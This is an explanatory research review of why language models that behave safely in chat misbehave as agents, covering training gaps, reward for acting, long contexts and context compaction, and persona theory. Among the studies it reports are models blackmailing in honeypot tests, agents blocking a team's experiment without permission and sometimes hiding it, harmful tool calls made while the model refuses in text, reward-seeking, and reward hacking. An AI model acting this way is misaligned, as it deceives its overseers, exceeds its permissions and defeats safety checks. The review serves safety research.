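The last two rows come from an experiment on how the researchers made the advice. Claude drafted each answer with the constitution's principles in its instructions, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution provided. Without the rewrite, the advice barely helped. So the quality of the answers mattered a lot in both formats, and much more than whether the model was acting or advising.

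Training on advice also seems to have generalized more broadly. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice did better overall than the models trained on honeypots. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that data.

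Kutasov and colleagues call the advice data very different from the tests, which is truer of its form than of its subject. They gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The scenarios came from those principles, and the users in them can reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The grid architect's question is about how much a machine should do without human approval, which is close to what goes wrong in the blackmail test. The experiment shows that lessons from chat can carry over to an agent, but not that ordinary chat training would have had the same effect.

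### Tools that the model never needed

Another experiment tested format more directly. Anthropic's usual harmlessness environments consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak from a user, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user messages in some of these environments but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human was always in the conversation. Even so, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests when these environments were mixed with the plain ones.

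A plausible mechanism is that models tie what they learn to accidental features of the training data, as Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training*. The open model Tülu 3, for example, had seen about 250 examples that reject a question's false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. It then also denied the true premise that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked a question in the same form. The error became rarer when the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples or added similar questions with true premises.

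Something similar could happen with refusals. If nearly every harmful request in training comes without tools, the model can learn to associate refusing partly with the absence of tools. Adding irrelevant tool definitions to some of those requests would weaken that association. This fits the finding by Rodríguez and colleagues that models refused less often when tools were merely visible, even when they were told to answer in prose. But Murray and colleagues studied only single answers in chat, so nobody has traced a refusal failure to tool definitions missing from training in this way.

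The experiment's new system prompts were also more complex, and some described a situation in which the harmful request would be acceptable. Practice with these prompts could account for some or all of the gain. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misconduct substantial in their introduction but small, though significant, in their results.

### Good behaviour that depends on the context

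A model that learned to behave well only in certain contexts could pass every chat test and still misbehave elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such models using a known effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. For instance, GPT-4o starts to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice after fine-tuning on code with security holes that the user didn't ask for.

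The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on such code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good chat. They tested it with eight open questions, including one about how to make a quick buck. After 10,000 good chats, misaligned answers had almost disappeared. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the bad training data. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common with this prompt.

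Even after this tenfold increase, the rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41%, or around 10 answers in 2,400, nearly all of them to two of the eight questions. In an earlier study, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time with prompts that suggested coding. The good chats therefore seem to have removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even in the context that resembled the bad data. Taken alone, this result is better evidence that chat training carries over than that it doesn't.

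Mixing the good and bad data had a much larger effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up to 90% of the data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data creates both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to features such as code templates. They suggest that good examples mainly reduce the general tendency.

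They changed only the prompt format and never gave the model tools. But they point to a 2025 Anthropic experiment that did change the mode. Its models had learned to cheat on their training tasks, and this led to misalignment. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

These results support the claim that good conduct can stay limited to contexts similar to those where a model learned it. They don't support the claim that the model falls back on its pretraining prior elsewhere, because the behaviour in the context that safety training didn't cover was learned from bad training data. A developer who sees good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour in an agent can't tell from that alone whether to add good examples or to look for harmful ones in the rest of the training data.

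### Whether missing agent examples are enough to explain the gap

Training on chat advice cut Sonnet 4's misconduct as an agent from 22% to about 1%, so a model can learn to behave well as an agent without examples of agents behaving well. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports independent evidence of the same kind from much smaller open models. Each model received a harmful request with a web address and could call a tool to fetch the page. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which contained a tool call.

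Mistral Nemo's rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes 3's by 54.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 19.6. All three still fetched the page in at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using the tool. Results for the other four models were unclear. Two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one began repeating fragments of tool calls, and the last lost almost a fifth of its harmless calls. Nawal and colleagues ran each model only once and call the experiment a pilot. Their harmless task, summarising the same page, is also easy to tell from a harmful one. Still, a drop of 61.5 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals learned in chat don't carry over to tool use.

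A defender of the view can reply that Anthropic's chat data lacked reasons rather than formats. Claude 4 had seen many refusals of harmful requests, but perhaps few explanations of why someone with a good goal shouldn't deceive people or evade oversight to reach it. The grid architect example gives such an explanation, which a model could apply to its own situation as an agent. This version explains why rewriting the advice had a much larger effect than 10,000 well-behaved honeypot transcripts. It also fits Kutasov and colleagues' interpretation that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning.

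The reply is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test. Anyone with access to the data can count the examples that include tools, but a gap in the reasons those examples cover is much easier to claim after a failure than to find before one. The reply also only partly explains the tool-definition result, because the users' requests there stayed the same. Some of the new system prompts may have given the model practice in weighing excuses, but if the tool definitions themselves helped, format matters too.

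There is also evidence that principles don't always carry over. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models chose which ship to send on a trading run under a fictional charter with seven rules. The models were first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the whole charter, then on worked examples that depended on only five of the rules. They learned those five fully. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that hadn't been trained on the charter documents. Gemma 3 27B complied 37% of the time, compared with 26%.

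These were invented trading rules, and the models learned them from documents. Ethical reasons may carry over better, because a model has already been trained on a lot of text about honesty and blackmail, and because the advice data shows the reasoning applied to a concrete problem.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test, since Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar honeypots and later models' training data could have included descriptions of it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still found agents overriding the people in charge in new scenarios. In one, an agent working at an AI lab objects to an experiment because of AI welfare concerns, but its team goes ahead. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked or changed the experiment without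 permission in 5 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates are not typical. But the Claude models seem to have acted on an ethical reason, so a lack of such reasons can't easily explain what they did. They may have lacked training on when an agent should object and then leave the decision to others, which Anthropic's best honeypot instructions did cover.

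Other training can also override principles a model has learned. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, and the rate fell to 13%. In chat, the model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

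## The view that training on agent tasks rewards acting over refusing

Training a model to finish agent tasks may teach it to act whenever it has tools, undoing some of the caution it learned earlier. Agentic training could therefore create new faults, in addition to those that gaps in safety training leave in place. If it does, the model should handle harmful requests worse as this training continues, even if the training tasks are harmless, whereas harmless tasks should make little difference if gaps in safety training are the only problem.

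### How a reward for success can strengthen a habit of acting

Developers score agent tasks with checks that a refusal can't pass, and a question to the user can't pass them either if nobody is there to answer. When every training task is harmless, considering whether the request is acceptable doesn't increase the reward. The model can therefore learn to call a tool before judging the request.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at booking a meeting room (the numbers are invented). In two it stops to ask whether the user is allowed to book, and in six it calls the booking tool at once. Three of those six calls succeed and earn a reward. GRPO, a common training method, compares attempts at the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If one update raises the combined probability of the successful attempts from 37.5% to 45%, and the other attempts shrink in proportion,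 each of the others becomes 12% less likely. The probability of calling the tool at once then rises from 75% to 78%, and the probability of asking first falls from 25% to 22%. Although the reward was only for the booking, the update also favors calling the tool without asking, because every successful attempt did that.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this side effect with an equation from evolutionary biology:

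ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an output shows a trait, T is the average of s over the model's outputs, and ω is the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. In the booking example, s is 1 for an immediate call and 0 otherwise. The covariance is 0.78 − 0.75 = 0.03, which is the three-point rise.

In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, only the quality of an answer affected the reward. Other traits still spread if they tended to accompany good answers and declined if they tended to accompany poor ones. The equation also closely tracked how much wrong hints influenced a very small Qwen model during training on arithmetic. This agreement is unsurprising because the equation is true by definition for any trait visible in the output. It measures how much a trait has spread but can't predict whether a habit learned on harmless tasks will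 carry over to harmful ones.

Training also can't select for or against a trait that none of the model's outputs show. If a model never refuses harmless tasks, training on them can't directly weaken its tendency to refuse. It could make the model more dangerous only indirectly, for example by strengthening a habit of starting every response with a tool call, including responses that would otherwise have started with a refusal.

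### Fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on harmless agent tasks and then tested them on harmful ones. They trained three small open models on web navigation and, separately, on coding, and trained GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash only on coding. This supervised fine-tuning used no reward, but every demonstration the models imitated showed an agent completing its task.

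| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed, before | Completed, after | Harmful tasks refused, before | Refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 24% | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27% | 54% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14% | 57% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63% | 72% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58% | 86% | 6% | 3% |
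| GPT-4o mini, code | 30% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% | 78% | 20% | 3% |

The models completed more harmful tasks after training in all eight comparisons, but a model can do that because it is more willing or because it is more skilled. Qwen2.5 neither refused nor completed 83% of the harmful web tasks before training and 30% afterwards. Its refusals rose from 2 of the 63 tasks to 8, so it had mostly become a better web agent. Llama's harmful completions on the web rose by 38 percentage points, of which 24 correspond to lost refusals and 14 to fewer failed attempts. Lost refusals account for more than half of the rise in four of the eight comparisons: Llama on both types of task, and GLM-4 and Gemini on code. Greater skill also makes a willing agent more dangerous, but it is not evidence that training taught the model to act instead of refusing.

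Even the drop in refusals may have little to do with tools. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on maths or medical knowledge also made models more harmful. To isolate the effect of agent tasks, they would have needed to train matching models on harmless chat. They also tested the models only on agent tasks, so we can't tell from the results whether they also refuse less often in chat.

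The researchers' remedy changes the first words of a response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model strongly favoured openings that started on the task. When the researchers began each response with "I can't", Llama refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

Prefix Injection Guard (PING) searches for a better opening for the agent's responses. Another model, such as GPT-4o, proposes five candidates in each of 20 rounds. The researchers score each candidate by how often the agent refuses harmful tasks and completes harmless ones, then put the best one at the start of every response. PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 on code, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points. Even with PING, Llama failed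 to refuse 64% of the harmful coding tasks. PING also does not change the model's weights, so the agent loses the protection whenever someone runs it without the prefix.

### Reinforcement learning for search

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested the effect of reward directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. The models earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for following a format of reasoning, searching and answering. The format reward encouraged searching itself, and the answer reward encouraged searching that led to correct answers.

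In normal use, the trained models refused harmful requests about as firmly as the originals. Qwen's refusal score was 91.8 out of 100 before training and 92.5 after, and Llama's was 96.2 before and 97.1 after. When the request was about money laundering, the trained Qwen refused and searched for something safe. But Llama still sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it had access to the web. A test that measured only refusals would have missed these queries, just as it would miss the forbidden calls that models in the GAP benchmark made while refusing in text.

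The researchers then made the models start searching before they could refuse. The original models became less safe, but the trained ones became much worse and often followed one harmful query with several more. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract reports that refusals fell by up to 41.2%, the safety of answers by up to 66.6% and the safety of queries by up to 82.4%, with declines appearing after as few as 50 training steps. The preprint gives smaller maximum falls of 23.8%, 31.8% and 69.6%. These are the worst results across several models and set-ups. In the preprint, a language model graded each response from 1 to 5, so a fall of 69.6% does not mean that 69.6% more requests led to harmful searches.

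Over 200 training steps in this condition, the models answered more questions correctly, but their queries became less safe. Yang and colleagues think the reward explains both changes. A query that closely matches the question is more likely to find the answer, so training favours close matches whatever the question is about. Before this training, the models more often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, which is a poor way to find what the user asked for.

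They also looked for directions in the models' internal activations that control how harmful their search queries are. Training gradually moved the queries towards the harmful end. For Qwen, the direction that best controlled the queries was almost unrelated to the refusal direction, which is associated with declining requests. Changing the activations along the refusal direction altered the wording of refusals but not the content of the queries. This could explain how a model keeps refusing in words while its searches become more harmful.

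As a remedy, Yang and colleagues subtracted reward whenever a query moved towards the harmful end of the direction. This restored queries to their original level of safety within 200 steps without making the answers less accurate. The training questions were all harmless, but the researchers had used 600 harmful requests to find the direction.

Compared with the fine-tuning study, this is better evidence that agentic training teaches something specific about acting. If the models had simply forgotten their safety training, their ordinary refusals should have weakened too. However, the models had a search tool in both conditions, so the experiment measures how training changed their use of the tool, not how chat differs from tool use. Given the original models' decline, missing coverage may also be part of the cause.

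### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model something more general than a habit of calling tools. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

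The researchers used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of made-up documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

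A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise in close to 87% of runs before it saw any documents. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

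The late checkpoint usually kept the promise when it believed that honesty would score well, whereas a model with a simple habit of acting would have broken it whatever the grader rewarded. A reward-seeking model could likewise refuse a harmful request in chat, where it expects refusals to be rewarded, and carry out the same request as an agent, where it expects only results to count. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders on agent tasks but not in ordinary chat. They tested only coding tasks, so this remains a hypothesis.

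The effect may also depend on the model or its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt, did not find it in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments (types of training task, each with its own tools and scoring).

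A hypothetical example shows why variety in training environments might matter. If 10,000 training attempts are spread equally across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn rewards in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn rewards in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

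Calling tools until the task is done works in nearly every environment that rewards only results, so varied agentic training could also make this a general habit. But such training could do the same for checking whether a request is harmful, if enough environments reward the model for checking.

### Why Anthropic saw improvement instead

Anthropic found that model behavior in its honeypot tests kept improving during reinforcement learning, which is one reason it blamed Claude 4's misconduct mostly on gaps in safety training. This result is compatible with the search study, because the difference most likely comes from what the training rewarded. Yang and colleagues rewarded correct answers and the right format, while every environment in Anthropic's experiment targeted harmlessness. In such an environment, a model that carries out a harmful request should receive a lower reward than one that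 declines. Training then weakens the tendency to act on those requests, by the same process that strengthens it when only success is rewarded.

Commercial training mixes many types of task, and a little data on good conduct may have a large effect. When OpenAI added a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human welfare to a broader training mix, the model improved on dozens of evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score). A small share of bad data can also have a large effect, as the 2% of profit-favouring examples did in the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues. The size of each part of the mix may therefore matter less than whether any part rewards the model for breaking its rules.

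Models can learn to pay attention to the grader even when developers reward harmlessness as well as success. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, reasoning about graders that the model did not write out increased over training.

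Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalties for bad behaviour can also backfire. If a monitor catches only some kinds of cheating, a penalty can teach the model to cheat in other ways. Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which developers remove after training. It prevented reward hacking in their experiments, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

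Model size explains the difference less convincingly. Yang and colleagues found the decline in models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Højmark and colleagues found growing reward-seeking in o3, a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2025. Larger models may learn more from the same safety training, but these studies also differ in tasks, rewards and tests. A more controlled comparison would give models of several sizes the same agentic training, with and without harmful tasks that reward refusal, and test every checkpoint in chat and with tools.

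## The view that long contexts weaken refusals and instructions

A model may also behave differently as an agent because its input is much longer. A chat request can be a single sentence, but an agent's input grows with every tool call. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes models that steer a robot arm over hundreds of steps, with every tool result and camera image kept in the same conversation. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the rule about avoiding it is tens of thousands of tokens back.

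An early instruction, such as the word limit in the water tank example, shares the model's attention with everything that comes after it. Safety training may also consist mostly of short examples, which would make a long input as unfamiliar as one with tools. If so, safeguards should also weaken in long chats. In August 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson told Gizmodo that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges. The spokesperson said they can become less reliable in long ones because parts of the safety training may degrade.

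A long agent run differs from a short prompt in its content and in the model's own earlier turns, as well as in length. Ten pages of tool logs may confuse a model more than ten pages of a novel. A model that has carried out forty requests in a row may carry out the forty-first because that continues the pattern. A test of length alone therefore has to hold the content and the earlier turns constant.

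### The same tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) kept the tools, tasks and model's role fixed and added filler to the input. It used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm and their harmless counterparts, in the easiest wording, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. The filler was random tokens, fiction, reference texts on the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came before or after the task.

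The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task. Scores include partial credit for completing some of the steps.

| Model | Claimed context window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 million tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens; zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% |
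| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points with the most filler | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then rose near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens; no longer tests | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens |

Grok's final refusal rate is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives about 10% while its results section describes a fall by half.

Random tokens contain no information about whether a request is harmful. If a model refuses more often after reading them, something other than the harm must be causing some of its refusals, as Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect. The increase is therefore not necessarily an improvement. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate came back down with 800,000 tokens of filler, although its performance kept getting worse. A developer can't assume that a refusal rate measured at one context length will hold at another, and an agent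 that refuses for reasons unrelated to harm may also abandon harmless work.

Lost ability is easy to mistake for a change in safety. With 200,000 tokens of filler, GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level. Its score on harmless tasks halved, so lost ability alone would have halved the harmful score too. The model also refused more harmful tasks, and the share it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, which multiplies the score by another 0.63. Together, the two effects would cut the score to about 0.32 of its original level (0.5 × 0.63), which accounts for roughly the whole drop, and lost ability is the larger part.

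Grok refused less often, but at 200,000 tokens it couldn't complete even harmless tasks, so it was hardly more dangerous. Some of its replies may have been too garbled to count as refusals. A model that stayed capable while refusing less would be a bigger worry. DeepSeek came closest to this, refusing slightly less and scoring somewhat higher on harmful tasks at lengths up to 50,000 tokens.

A small share of refusals came only after the model had called at least one tool. This share grew in long contexts, especially for Grok. A model that refuses this late may already have looked up what the user wanted.

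### What fills the context

Among fillers of equal length, fiction reduced GPT-4.1 nano's performance on harmful tasks the least, followed by reference texts, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Performance also declined more slowly when the filler came before the task, which left the task right next to the model's response. *AgentLongBench* (2026) likewise reports that agents' accuracy drops sharply in longer episodes, but that length alone doesn't explain the failures. At the same total length, agents did worse when they had to find the answer in dense tool logs.

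Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tried to separate the effects of a context's length and content on how well models follow instructions. Twelve models read eight formatting rules in a file, then worked through a server fault. In some runs, Gamage added 20 definitions of cloud tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. This raised the share of runs with a broken rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Definitions of similar length but unrelated to cloud work had 38% of that effect on Gemini and none on Llama. This suggests that content mattered more than length, although Llama's 7.3-point increase is small enough to be chance.

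The paper mainly claims that models stop following prohibitions in long conversations but keep following requirements. Without the extra definitions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but included a required incident number every time. However, this claim depends heavily on the bullet-point result. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed a ban on the word "however" in every run, and from the start, Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 runs, so long conversations don't have this effect on every model.

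Gamage also points out that a model's earlier bullet points remain in its context and that the model may copy them. Some of the decline could therefore come from this copying rather than from the distance to the rule.

### The pull of earlier turns

The best evidence on how earlier turns affect later behavior comes from a stock-trading simulation in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). An agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. Several models kept their old investments or continued to buy profitable stocks, and this goal drift was greater when the first phase was longer.

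Arike and colleagues tested length alone by replacing the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case and barely grew with length. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier turns with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense turns. They call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense can't call its tools, and that counts as complete drift. The experiment therefore shows that models copy earlier turns, but not that they adopt a goal from them.

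*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. All of them kept to their goal, apart from minor fluctuations, over 30 steps of emails and news that argued against it, while the older GPT-4o mini did not. But when Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, they drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading tests.

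In another test, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit with reasoning off, but usually switched to the new goal with reasoning on. So earlier turns can outweigh the system prompt in one mode and not in another. The effect also depends on the task, since most models in a hospital version of the simulation recovered after taking over a run that had already drifted from its goal.

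These experiments test goals rather than refusals. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing refusals. It uses simulated users, some of whom start with legitimate requests and work up to forbidden ones, in conversations that last 14.7 turns on average. The rate of unsafe completions ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 4%. Some failures came only after several safe steps. But the users also adapt their arguments to the agent's replies, so these rates combine the effects of conversation length and persistent persuasion.

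### Rules that disappear from the context

In very long runs, an instruction may no longer be in the input. When the context gets too full, many harnesses have a model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent obeys at first, but the summary later leaves out the instruction to wait, and the agent deletes ten emails when the user asks it to continue.

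*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this in seven models. Each model read a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did a series of harmless tasks and then received a request that broke the rule. No model carried out the request while the rule was visible. After the context was compacted into a summary, the models carried it out in 30% of runs. The rate returned to zero when Chen added the rule back after the summary.

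One of Chen's tests separates the effect of a missing rule from that of context length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule with the full context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was added back to the summary. The omission clearly caused those failures. But 5,900 tokens is short for an agent, so the model might still follow a visible rule less reliably after 100,000 tokens.

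Compaction explains forgotten instructions much better than lost refusals. It raised violations by 50 points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for requests that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A refusal learned in training doesn't depend on a sentence that a summary can drop. In a smaller test, compaction didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness kept intact.

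Rules that a user adds during a session are the most likely to be lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

### Whether length explains the gap between modes

The models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused less often with tools than without them, even though the requests were short, so the gap doesn't require a long context.

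A long context without tools also does little to weaken most models' refusals of openly harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden requests, included a control that put openly harmful requests into up to 64,000 tokens of other text. The average share of safe outcomes across 15 models fell only from 100% to 95%, and 11 of them stayed at 96% or higher. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, falling to 55%. The test may miss a weaker effect on borderline requests, because these requests are easy to recognise and any response that didn't fully deliver what was asked counted as safe.

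Context length could still widen a gap that has other causes. Takehi and colleagues tested a model on image requests it had refused without tools. With tools available, it almost always refused if it made no tool calls, and it refused less often the more calls it made. They attribute this to the harmful request getting buried under tool results. But a model that refuses immediately doesn't need to call a tool, while one that is already complying will call several. The number of calls may therefore result from compliance rather than cause it.

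The second experiment by Takehi and colleagues is better evidence. They discarded the model's final answer, showed it the original question and image again, and had it answer without further tool calls. The new message didn't mention safety, yet failures to refuse fell by 7.6% on average. They describe this as a partial remedy, so the figure is probably a relative reduction, which would be about 3 percentage points, or half the average increase seen with tools. Repeating the question may have helped by putting it closer to the answer, but the model also got a second attempt and could no longer call tools, and either change alone might have helped.

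They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the image unchanged. The models failed to refuse 34.0% of requests with one version of the tool and 34.2% with the other. New information from the zoom therefore can't explain the failures, but the extra text or the act of calling a tool still could.

To measure whether length widens the gap between chat and tool use, a study would need to test the same requests in both modes, with short and long inputs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving a model tools lowers its refusal rate from 90% to 70% when the input is short. If the rate falls from 85% to 65% when the input is long, length has made both modes slightly worse but left the gap at 20 points. If it falls from 85% to 45%, length has doubled the gap to 40 points. None of these studies makes all four measurements. Even if length affected both modes equally, it would cause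 more trouble for agents in practice because their contexts are much longer.

Training can probably reduce the problem. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training one of them to remember kept it aligned for longer. The company gives no figures, but the result suggests that the problem is partly another gap in training rather than a limit of long contexts.

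## The view that the model takes on a different role

A model may also infer from its context what kind of character it is and what situation it is in. A chat prompt usually looks like the start of a conversation with a careful assistant. The blackmail test looks more like the start of a thriller, in which an AI called Alex has a mission, access to a company's email and a few hours before a man with a secret replaces it. If the model writes what such a character would do next, it may write a threat, even if it would refuse to help a chat user blackmail someone. On this view, the agent prompt suggests a different character from the one that safety training shaped.

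### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a model has to represent what the speaker wants and believes. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, someone who chats with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

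Proponents of this view predict that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways, because someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code probably has other bad traits too. It could also explain why inoculation prompting works. Developers using this method change the training prompt so that it openly requests the bad behaviour. Writing insecure code on request suggests obedience rather than malice, so the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

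Giving a model a name can also change its behaviour. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers told a model many times in training that an AI called Pangolin answers in German, but never showed it an example of Pangolin doing so. When they asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. An agent can also take on a human role. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, describes a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

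The theory alone doesn't explain differences between modes, because a single Assistant should have the same values whether it is chatting or calling tools. The role view needs the further claim that agent prompts move the model away from the Assistant or bring out another character.

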